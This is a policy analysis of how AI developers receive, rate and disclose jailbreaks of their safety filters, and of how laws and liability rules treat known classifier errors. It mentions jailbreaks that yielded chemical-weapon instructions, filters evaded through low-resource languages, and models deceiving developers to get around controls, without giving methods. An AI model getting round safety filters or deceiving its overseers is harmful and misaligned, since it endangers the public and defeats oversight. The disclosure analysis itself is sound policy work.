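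Google's position is common. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws specifically. Three of the eleven companies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports about them, compared with nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model. The likely reason for the difference, as Piao and colleagues suggest, is that model extraction threatens the company's own property.

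The companies say they exclude AI flaws partly because the results are hard to reproduce, the model is behaving as expected, or the flaw has no measurable effect on security. Google's policy also states that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". A company can reasonably decline to promise a complete repair on that basis, but it is a poor reason to refuse reports of particular failures.

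### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers also need to decide which reports to handle first. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that add no danger, through low, medium and high, to CJS-4 for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

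An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. Suppose a researcher privately reports a way to make a model help find certain kinds of software weakness. The assessor might score it like this:

| Axis | What it measures | The invented finding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Saves an expert some time, but many results are wrong | 2 out of 4 |
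| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of task it works on | Works on a few kinds of weakness | Low |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill a working attack requires | Usually works by the second try | High |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Took months of specialist work, and the researcher is keeping it secret | 0 |

If the total puts the finding at CJS-2, the assessor can raise that level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the flaw has no near-term repair, so a developer that expects to need a year could rate the finding CJS-3. This rule is sensible because a flaw that stays open for a year gives attackers more time and makes interim measures more important. It is also the opposite of excluding jailbreaks from a reporting programme because they are hard to fix.

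If someone posted the technique online, the discoverability score would rise to its maximum. Capability gain compares the jailbroken model with other tools available at the time, so if every rival's model could do the same thing a year later, that score would fall even though the filter still had the flaw. A score of zero on that axis makes the whole finding CJS-0. This is reasonable for measuring added danger, but it could reward a developer for waiting instead of fixing the filter.

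Under the same rule, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June would rate at or near the bottom of the scale if, as Anthropic said, much weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic may well be right, but a company with a stake in the rating should not decide it alone. Resilient Cyber argues that an independent standards body should own the scale, since people would also distrust a scoring system for software flaws if software companies controlled it.

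Resilient Cyber also criticises the scale for ignoring where a model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a system that can change a company's computers than in a customer service chatbot. The standard scores for software security flaws, which run from 0 to 10, have had the same problem. The US government's cybersecurity agency recently stopped basing its repair deadlines on them and now uses a method that also considers circumstances such as whether attackers are using the flaw.

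CNAS proposed four different axes for assessing jailbreaks in June. One is "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. This would partly address Resilient Cyber's concern, because a jailbreak that keeps working through a long task can do more damage.

Neither scale measures harm from false positives. Suppose a developer could repair the hypothetical finding in two ways, one blocking 1,000 more harmless requests a day and the other 100,000. The severity score would be the same either way, and it would not show whether either repair was worth making. A filter that blocked every question about computers would have no jailbreaks to score. A developer that uses either scale to set priorities therefore needs a separate estimate of how much each repair would harm legitimate users.

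### Reporting channels and secrecy

The channels for reporting a jailbreak differ greatly between companies, and even within Anthropic. The table shows the main ones in the second half of 2026.

| Developer and subject | How to report | Secrecy | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity (Fable 5) | Programme open to anyone | Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing | None |
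| Anthropic, biology | Programme for accepted applicants | Agreement covers even repaired jailbreaks | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology | Private programme for accepted applicants | Agreement covers all findings | $50,000 |
| Google | Feedback tools in each product | No special terms | None |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address for safety reports | No special terms | None |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme | Not applicable | None |

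OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty an ongoing programme in July and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. For an earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* allows participants to say that they took part, but not to reveal any jailbreak without permission, "even resolved ones". Anthropic judges each submission against an internal rubric.

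Anthropic's help page, *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, has offered a form for submitting universal biology jailbreaks without joining the bounty programme. So Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they say that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty programme, or who refuses to sign, has nowhere safe to report a biology jailbreak. But the form is useful only if someone acts on the reports, and their broader complaint is that researchers can't tell whether anyone will.

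Barton-Cooper's own experience supports this. In October 2025 he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many developers, but it has still found that they dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable and don't guarantee a repair. Developers may also hesitate to invite reports that could later be used as evidence against them.

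Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a working biology jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, and the method might still work on other models after one company has blocked it. But a secrecy agreement with no end date is broader than that danger requires. A researcher could safely say that a serious flaw existed, when the company learned of it and how long the repair took, without revealing the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a roughly similar arrangement in which researchers would keep prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable waiting period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers.

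Anthropic already accepts time limits when it reports flaws in others' software. It uses Claude to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic (2026) says it notifies the maintainers privately and gives them time to issue a fix before details become public. It could reasonably insist on more secrecy for flaws involving biology than for ordinary software bugs, but this does not justify hiding how long a completed repair took.

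Indefinite secrecy also makes it harder for injured people to sue. A court can generally order a researcher to testify despite a non-disclosure agreement, but someone harmed by an attacker who used a jailbreak would first have to learn that a researcher had reported it.

Companies that promise to respond to a reported flaw within a set time can usually keep that promise by replying to an email, without repairing anything. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws gave a timeline for responding, compared with 31% of other policies. Anthropic has gone further for the most severe cybersecurity jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It says it will start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and that it is setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It has not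 set a similar deadline for less extreme flaws, which are likely to be much more common.

These bounties reward people for finding harmful requests that a filter misses. None of them would pay a pharmacist who proved that a filter blocked most questions about a common medicine. Paying for well-documented reports of false positives would probably be cheap, and these reports would usually need less secrecy than reports of jailbreaks. They would also give developers evidence about users who now tend to give up or switch to another model.

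### One report for many developers

Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so reporting one to a single developer may leave the others exposed. CERT/CC tried to coordinate a response to two such jailbreaks in 2025. It notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published a notice on 25 April, according to its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025).

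Of the seven companies, only DeepSeek supplied a statement. It called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in its system's architecture. CERT/CC listed the status of the other six as unknown, although it wrote in its summary that various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. Customers could not tell from the notice which filters still had the flaw. A coordinator can inform companies of an error but can't force them to repair it or even answer.

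FLARE-AI, a free tool released in July 2026, is meant to make flaws easier to report. In the paper *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most did not collect details that developers need, such as the model version and whether the person used the model through a website or another company's product.

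A FLARE-AI report has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The reporter states whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, then sees only the questions that apply. The form produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests developers, security agencies and public databases that should receive it. The reporter chooses among them or just downloads the file. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy by default, which reduces the risk that attackers could steal a collection of reports on unrepaired flaws.

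Reports sent to CERT/CC go to experts who can arrange disclosure with the affected companies, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes. These experts can also give a flaw a public identification number, as they do for software vulnerabilities. Sending a dated report of a known error to several independent organisations would make it harder for the developer to claim later that nobody had told it.

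FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw, so in principle a user could report false positives through it. But at launch it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). There is also no evidence yet that it leads to faster repairs, a question Longpre and colleagues leave for future research.

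Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks all year, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo it would help researchers publish, and pay them from a fund financed by developers. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long repairs took.

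CNAS proposes giving a similar job to two US government bodies, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity and decide when to disclose it. Government testers could handle secret information more easily, and officials would have a better basis for deciding whether to restrict a model. But foreign researchers and companies may be reluctant to report unrepaired flaws to an intelligence agency, which might use them for its own purposes. An independent body seems better suited to receive reports, provided the companies that fund it do not control the severity ratings.

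A clearinghouse would still need to decide what to do when an embargo ends before the developer has repaired the flaw. Software researchers can publish the details to put pressure on the developer, but publishing a working biology jailbreak would endanger people who have no say in when the flaw is repaired. The clearinghouse could instead publish the developer's name, the severity level and the number of days since the report. It should also publish how many more harmless requests each repair blocks. Otherwise, a developer could improve its repair times by blocking more legitimate work.

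## What developers must disclose about a known error

Once a developer has measured an error, or a researcher has privately reported one, the developer has to decide whom else to tell. Each audience needs different information:

| Audience | What it needs to know | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Person flagged | That a classifier flagged them, why, and whether it often gets such cases wrong | Send the right evidence, appeal or sue |
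| Business customer | Error rates for its own kind of cases, and any change in them | Add human review, move the threshold or switch supplier |
| Regulator | The exact failure, its cause, the harm so far and the repair date | Order a repair, warn others or impose a fine |
| Investors | What the error could cost the company | Sell shares, question managers or sue over misleading filings |
| Public | How often the classifier errs, and for whom | Avoid the product or press for a repair |

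Recent AI laws focus on reports to regulators, mostly about disasters. They seldom require a developer to disclose an error that has not yet harmed anyone, and they address over-blocking even less.

### Notices to individuals and customers

A useful notice identifies the step that may have gone wrong. If Michigan had explained that MiDAS spread quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, claimants would have known to send payslips showing when they stopped work.

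EU data protection law gives some people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied. If a company says this would expose trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. But the ruling concerns how a system reached its result, not how often it is wrong, so a company could probably comply without mentioning a known error.

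The EU's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide on public benefits, to tell deployers what accuracy to expect and which known circumstances could reduce it. The Act does not treat financial fraud detection as high-risk, so a bank that rents a fraud filter will still depend mainly on its contract for this information.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious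 injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as a biological attack planned with the model's help.
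- The developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially increases catastrophic risk.

Deception by the model is the only kind of incident a developer may have to report when no harm has occurred. A developer that finds its biology filter misses one in ten dangerous requests therefore doesn't have to report the error unless a catastrophe follows. On the known facts, Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 would not have been reportable either. Over-blocking is never reportable, because a model that refuses to answer is not helping to build a weapon, committing a crime or escaping control.

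Other parts of the law apply to known errors indirectly. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. A known gap that changes the assessment should affect that summary. All covered developers must also list generally applicable restrictions on use. This requirement would cover a policy of handing most biology questions to a weaker model, but not the number of harmless questions blocked by mistake. A system card can satisfy these duties, so even a hidden restriction like Fable 5's might comply if the card mentioned it.

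The ban on misleading statements is probably more useful. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knows of a jailbreak that defeats its biology filter may be able to stay silent, but it takes a legal risk if it advertises the filter as robust. Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks, so if a developer promises in its framework to repair serious gaps by a deadline, that promise becomes enforceable.

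Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The law protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report dangers or violations, but not outside researchers bound by a bounty programme's secrecy agreement.

California may go further. In November 2026, the Governor announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order emergency shutdowns (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement leaves open whether developers would have to report a filter failure that has harmed nobody.

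### New York's RAISE Act

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

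The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered some errors that had not yet caused harm. Developers would have had to report a "critical failure" of technical controls if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could well have met that test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. Under the final version, a developer probably does not have to report such a jailbreak unless serious harm follows. Neither version required developers to report over-blocking.

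The original wording was the better rule for known errors because it required evidence of increased risk. That requirement would have kept trivial misses out of the reports without making the state wait for a report until people had been injured or killed.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. For high-risk systems, it includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so over-blocking can count. If a benefits classifier wrongly cuts off claimants because of their ethnicity, its developer may have to report the error even if nobody is physically hurt.

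An error with no such result is not a serious incident, but Article 20 of the Act still covers some of these errors. A developer that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate and inform the authorities, even if no harm has occurred. This is the closest of these rules to a general duty to disclose a dangerous known error.

In 2026 the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. This in effect postpones incident reporting too, because that duty depends on whether a system counts as high-risk.

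The EU did not postpone the separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Since August 2025 their developers have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and the Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health.

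Developers that sign the code also give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. A jailbreak that reliably defeats a biology filter could undermine it before anyone is hurt. Over-blocking would rarely affect the explanation, but it could count as a serious incident if, for example, a filter blocked an urgent medical question and someone was seriously harmed as a result.

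### What companies tell investors

Reports of serious incidents under the AI Act go to authorities, not the public. American securities law, by contrast, requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to publish their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these filings cover harm from AI. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks named in the filings into 24 types, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check whether the company had named that type of risk before the incident and whether it named it in its next filing.

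| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false chatbot answers and security flaws, but only 2% of broad social harms such as disinformation. Coverage has improved since 2022, when 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that never appeared in filings. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026.

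These figures overstate how much companies disclose, because a general warning that AI can make mistakes may count as disclosure even though it gives almost no information about a known error. Companies rarely became more specific even after an incident. Among the 845 incidents whose risk type appeared in the company's disclosures both before and after the incident, companies left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of cases and reworded it without adding anything about the risk in another 44%. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

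Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose harm to outsiders in their filings mainly when it threatens to cost them money. The study did not measure those costs, so companies may also have mentioned AI because it was fashionable. But the results on fraud fit the conclusion. Filings missed 42% of fraud and scam incidents, many of which involved criminals misusing a platform that was largely immune from claims by the victims. If the people harmed by a classifier can't sue, investors have less reason to care about its errors, and the company has less reason to disclose them.

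A company that warns investors about a risk must be careful about presenting a known problem as a mere possibility. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook for warning that someone could misuse its users' data when this had already happened. By the same reasoning, "our filters may fail" could mislead investors if the company knows that a filter is failing and the failure is financially important. Most errors at large companies don't meet that last condition. The study's reach is limited for this reason, and because it relies on news coverage and excludes private companies such as OpenAI.

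### Publishing error profiles

The law could instead require operators to publish how often their classifiers are wrong. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue for this in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, a legal article that uses examples but no new data. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to act for others can serve their own interests unobserved. Cofone and Strandburg treat operators of important classifiers as agents of the public, and argue that operators can use trade secret claims to hide neglect or bias.

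An error profile consists of the false positive and false negative rates, overall and for each relevant group.

Cofone and Strandburg propose disclosure in stages:

1. The developer calculates the error profile, and the deployer publishes it along with the share of each group that the classifier flags.
2. If the errors fall heavily on one side or on one group, the law presumes a problem, and the operator must justify the pattern.
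3. If the justification fails, the operator reveals more, such as the sources of its training data, the variables or redacted code. Sensitive parts can go to an auditor, regulator or court under a confidentiality order.

An operator that cannot produce even an estimated error profile fails the minimum standard, and policymakers could ban its classifier until the operator produces one. TransUnion, which could not identify a single correct alert, would have struggled to meet this standard. Bank of America would have had to explain why its cash machine indicator flagged every report of theft.

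The presumption needs to be rebuttable, because a bad-looking profile can have an innocent cause. Cofone and Strandburg cite PredPol, a crime prediction program whose predictions were wrong 99.4% to 99.9% of the time, and blame police departments for caring about missed crimes but not false alarms. That may be true, but crime is so rare at any given place and time that the figures could be this high even if the police cared about both. A gap between groups doesn't prove neglect either. If harmful cases are more common in one group, an imperfect classifier generally cannot have both the same error rates and the same share of correct flags in each.

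There is some evidence that publicizing a problem leads companies to fix it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings, and that AI companies narrowed gaps in their systems' error rates that an independent audit had exposed.

### Whether disclosure helps people evade the filter

Operators often object that disclosure teaches wrongdoers how to avoid detection. Cofone and Strandburg think this is a serious danger only when four conditions hold: the classifier relies on imperfect indicators, the disclosure concerns something people can change, the change is worthwhile for them, and it improves their result without making them more deserving of it.

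A claimant who sent in payslips after learning how MiDAS misread quarterly wages would not meet the last condition, because the payslips would correct a mistake. But a person on the sanctions list who knew that TransUnion's proposed rule discarded matches with birth years more than ten years apart could avoid a match by giving a birth year eleven years off. TransUnion could safely have published how often its alerts were wrong and shown the exact rule only to the Treasury.

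But error profiles can raise a legitimate concern about evasion, contrary to the article's claim that they raise none. Suppose an AI safety filter misses 2% of dangerous requests overall but 30% of those written in Welsh. If the developer published the second figure, attackers would learn that they could evade the filter more often by translating their requests into Welsh, which takes almost no effort.

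In that case, the developer could publish the 2% figure at once, give the breakdown to a regulator or independent auditor, and publish the breakdown after repairing the filter. The delay needs a fixed limit, or a developer could keep the breakdown secret by never finishing the repair. SB 53 has a useful rule for documents that a developer redacts for security or similar reasons. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and must keep the full version for five years.

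Coarse figures can hide poor results for a small group, as a global average can for Palestinian Arabic on Meta's platforms, so someone independent has to see the details. According to the Governor of California, the state has recently passed laws to set up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems and a registry of AI auditors. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work may be reluctant to report bad results, so it matters who pays the auditor.

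The argument that disclosure helps attackers evade the filter is much weaker for false positives. If the filter wrongly blocked 40% of harmless medical questions in Welsh, publishing that figure would do little to help attackers, but Welsh speakers would learn that they should use another service. Developers could usually publish detailed rates of over-blocking immediately, even when they have good reason to delay the corresponding figures for missed harm.

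### Whether written records discourage testing

A company's written record of an error can become evidence against it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a state bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, then backed away after a public backlash. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that fear of liability stopped it from testing anything.

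An invented example shows that the incentive still exists. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a classifier has a serious error, which will do $2 million of harm if nobody tests the classifier. A $50,000 test would find the error, and a $300,000 repair would limit the harm to $500,000. Victims recover 80% of their losses if the company has a written record of the error, but only 20% if it has none.

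| Company's choice and the law | Company's expected cost |
|---|---|
| No test | $120,000 |
| Test, with the record usable in court | $260,000 |
| Test, with the record protected so that victims recover 20% | $170,000 |
| No test, but courts count the failure to test against the company, so victims recover 50% | $300,000 |

Testing benefits society because it reduces the expected total cost of harm, testing and repairs from $600,000 to $290,000. But the company saves $140,000 by not testing. Protecting the test record from use against the company reduces this saving but doesn't eliminate it, and leaves victims with less compensation. Penalising companies for not testing makes testing the cheaper choice, even if the record can still be used against them. Negligence law can impose such a penalty when a reasonable company would have tested. The EU's Product Liability Directive has a similar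 effect because it judges companies by what the best available knowledge could have revealed.

Even if the law makes a company test its classifier, the company can avoid writing down candid analysis. Limited legal protection for that analysis may still encourage the company to write it. In American law, people suing over a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on its probable cause as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts. Hospitals can keep certain safety analyses out of court, but not the patient's medical record. A similar rule for classifiers could protect a company's analysis of why a filter failed, while leaving its test scores, users' complaints and the date it learned of the error available to claimants.

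SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it does not stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own copy. If legislators add stronger protection, it should end when a developer leaves a reported error in place without a repair or an interim measure. Otherwise, a company could use a confidential report to shield its own delay.

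## Proposals for dividing liability

Better disclosure helps people discover and prove an error, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss. Scholars, companies and legislators have proposed five main ways to decide. The developer could have to pay for every loss, or only for losses that result from unreasonable conduct. The developer and deployer could be jointly liable and have to correct errors quickly. The law could protect developers from liability if they meet safety standards, or it could rely on insurance whose price rises with the risk.

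An invented case shows how the results differ. A developer sells access to an AI model with a cybersecurity filter, and another company, the deployer, builds the model into a coding tool. In March a researcher tells the developer that the filter misses requests for malware phrased in a certain way. Retraining will take until September. A rule blocking that phrasing would take a week and cost $20,000, but the developer doesn't add it. In June a criminal uses the tool to attack a dental clinic, which loses $1 million. The police never find the criminal, and the clinic has no contract with either company. In this example, courts compensate this kind of loss.

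### Making the developer pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that losses should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Here that is clearly the developer, because its $20,000 rule would protect every potential victim at once. Without it, each clinic would have to strengthen its own defences against an attack it doesn't know is coming.

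Under strict liability, the developer would owe the clinic $1 million even if it had added the rule and the criminal had got around it. The court would not have to decide whether the developer had tried hard enough. The developer would also have to weigh the full cost of the error against the cost of repair, so it would have less reason to delay retraining.

The developer is not always the party best able to prevent an error. In Michigan, the unemployment agency could have stopped issuing automatic fraud findings more easily than its vendors could have corrected every mismatch in the wage data. Calabresi's principle allows for this because it places liability on whoever can best prevent the particular error. But if courts have to decide who that is in every case, strict liability loses much of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

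Others worry that liability could hinder innovation. Hyperdimensional points out that Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers all had limits on liability. Too heavy a burden on developers could also favour large firms and steer research towards uses with little legal risk, according to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023).

A supporter of strict liability can reply that developers can spread the cost among their customers. If a filter's errors cost outsiders $10 million a year and the product has 5 million customers, full compensation would add $2 to each customer's annual bill. A developer that could not sell its product at that price would be relying on victims to subsidise it. This reply is good but incomplete, because some products benefit people who never pay for them, and the developer can't charge those people to cover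 its liability. The vaccine example suggests a solution. Congress limited the manufacturers' liability and set up a fund for people whom the vaccines seriously injured, though the fund has paid few claims.

### Liability for unreasonable conduct

Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin took a more moderate position in the AI LEAD Act, which they introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a failure to use reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

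The clinic would probably win under this liability rule because, by the Hand formula, $20,000 is very little to spend to prevent a foreseeable $1 million loss. If the developer had added the rule to its classifier and the criminal had found another phrasing, the clinic would probably bear its own loss. The main argument for this result is that a developer shouldn't have to pay for attacks that no sensible precaution would have stopped. The liability rule also gives clinics a reason to keep backups.

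Critics doubt that courts can define reasonable care for AI. Hyperdimensional notes that lawyers have struggled to define a standard of care for software developers. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that machine-learning systems can also behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee. Both problems are much smaller for known errors, because the developer already knows what the filter gets wrong and a court can ask whether the developer should have taken a particular precaution at a particular price.

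A negligence rule has another weakness, even when the error is known. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a company that has taken reasonable care has no financial reason to consider the remaining accidents when it decides how much to sell. An AI developer in this position could offer a risky model to ten times as many people and owe no damages for the extra attacks. A court could treat the scale of the release as part of reasonable care, but judges would find it hard to decide how many customers are too many.

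### Joint liability and quick correction

Kretschmer and colleagues, who work in law and economics, wrote while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. They would divide liability according to whether the system keeps changing after deployment and where the problem with its data comes from:

| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System continuously updated |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes, or useful data are missing | Developer | Developer |
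| People manipulate the system, or nobody invests enough in its data | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

Kretschmer and colleagues give the example of a camera that reads number plates at a car park. They say the developer should supply an update if the country changes the design of its plates, but the operator should guard against drivers with fake plates. For a chatbot that learns from its users, they say the developer and the operator should both be liable for attacks. In the invented case, they would presumably hold both companies liable to the clinic, because the criminal manipulated a system that the developer keeps updating.

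They would also require both companies to correct unlawful results "expeditiously", and forbid the developer from passing this duty on to its customers by contract. They accept that nobody can retrain a model after every complaint, so they want the developer and deployer to work out fast solutions together, which may differ between uses. In effect, this is a duty to adopt interim measures, and it suits known errors better than the other proposals do. It would have given the developer in the invented case a strong reason to warn the deployer in March, because the deployer could have blocked the phrasing in its own tool.

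Courts usually let a defendant that has paid the victim recover a share from the others, so the deployer would lose out under the proposal only if the developer could not pay. The proposal may still seem unfair to a deployer that rents a filter and can neither inspect nor repair it, and Kretschmer and colleagues themselves note that the company in direct contact with the user may lack the knowledge or power to fix an error. But someone has to bear the risk that the developer cannot pay, and the deployer at least chose its supplier, whereas the clinic chose neither company.

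A duty to correct "expeditiously" could mean within a day or within a year, so regulators would need to set deadlines for different kinds of error. The duty also covers only results that are already unlawful, which excludes many false positives. For example, the false positive that lost Péter, the Hungarian toxicologist, his €40,000 contract may have been lawful.

### Protection for meeting a standard

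Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, suggested two compromises in which developers would accept safety standards in return for protection from lawsuits. In one, a central regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration would set the standards. In the other, companies or a standards body would agree on best practices, and a developer that followed them would have an "effective safe harbor". A startup with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on its own precautions and insurance. Ball has since joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*.

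Under published standards, a developer would know in advance what it had to do, and small companies could follow a list instead of guessing what a jury might expect. But a filter can meet every standard at release and turn out a month later to have a serious error. If the standards cover only testing before release, the developer in the invented case would owe the clinic nothing, even though it ignored the researcher's report for three months.

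Legislators could make a developer's protection from liability depend on what it does after release. For example, the developer might have to add an interim measure within two weeks of confirming an error and retrain the classifier by a fixed date. A developer that missed either deadline would lose its protection for harm caused by that error.

### Illinois SB 3444

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, combines broad protection with weak conditions. It would shield developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or at a computing cost above $100 million, from liability for a "critical harm" unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly.

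The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it, defines a critical harm as one involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

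To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its risk assessments at release. These conditions would not apply if the developer foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. The bill does not require developers to fix anything after release.

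A known error could still defeat the protection. Recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so a developer that measured a dangerous gap and ignored it might be liable, while one that responded slowly or incompetently would probably keep the protection. The threshold also produces an odd result, because a careless developer could owe damages if its model helped someone injure 99 people with a chemical weapon, but nothing if it helped injure 100.

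*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who criticized the bill. Anat Lior said that for highly dangerous activities, the law typically disregards whether the defendant was at fault. Gabriel Weil, who has helped lawmakers draft bills that would increase developers' liability, said the bill would give developers "near total protection" for meeting a very weak requirement. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

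Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that OpenAI had testified for the bill and that the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". In April, an OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability protection. She said that some people had mistaken the company's silence on that provision for an endorsement.

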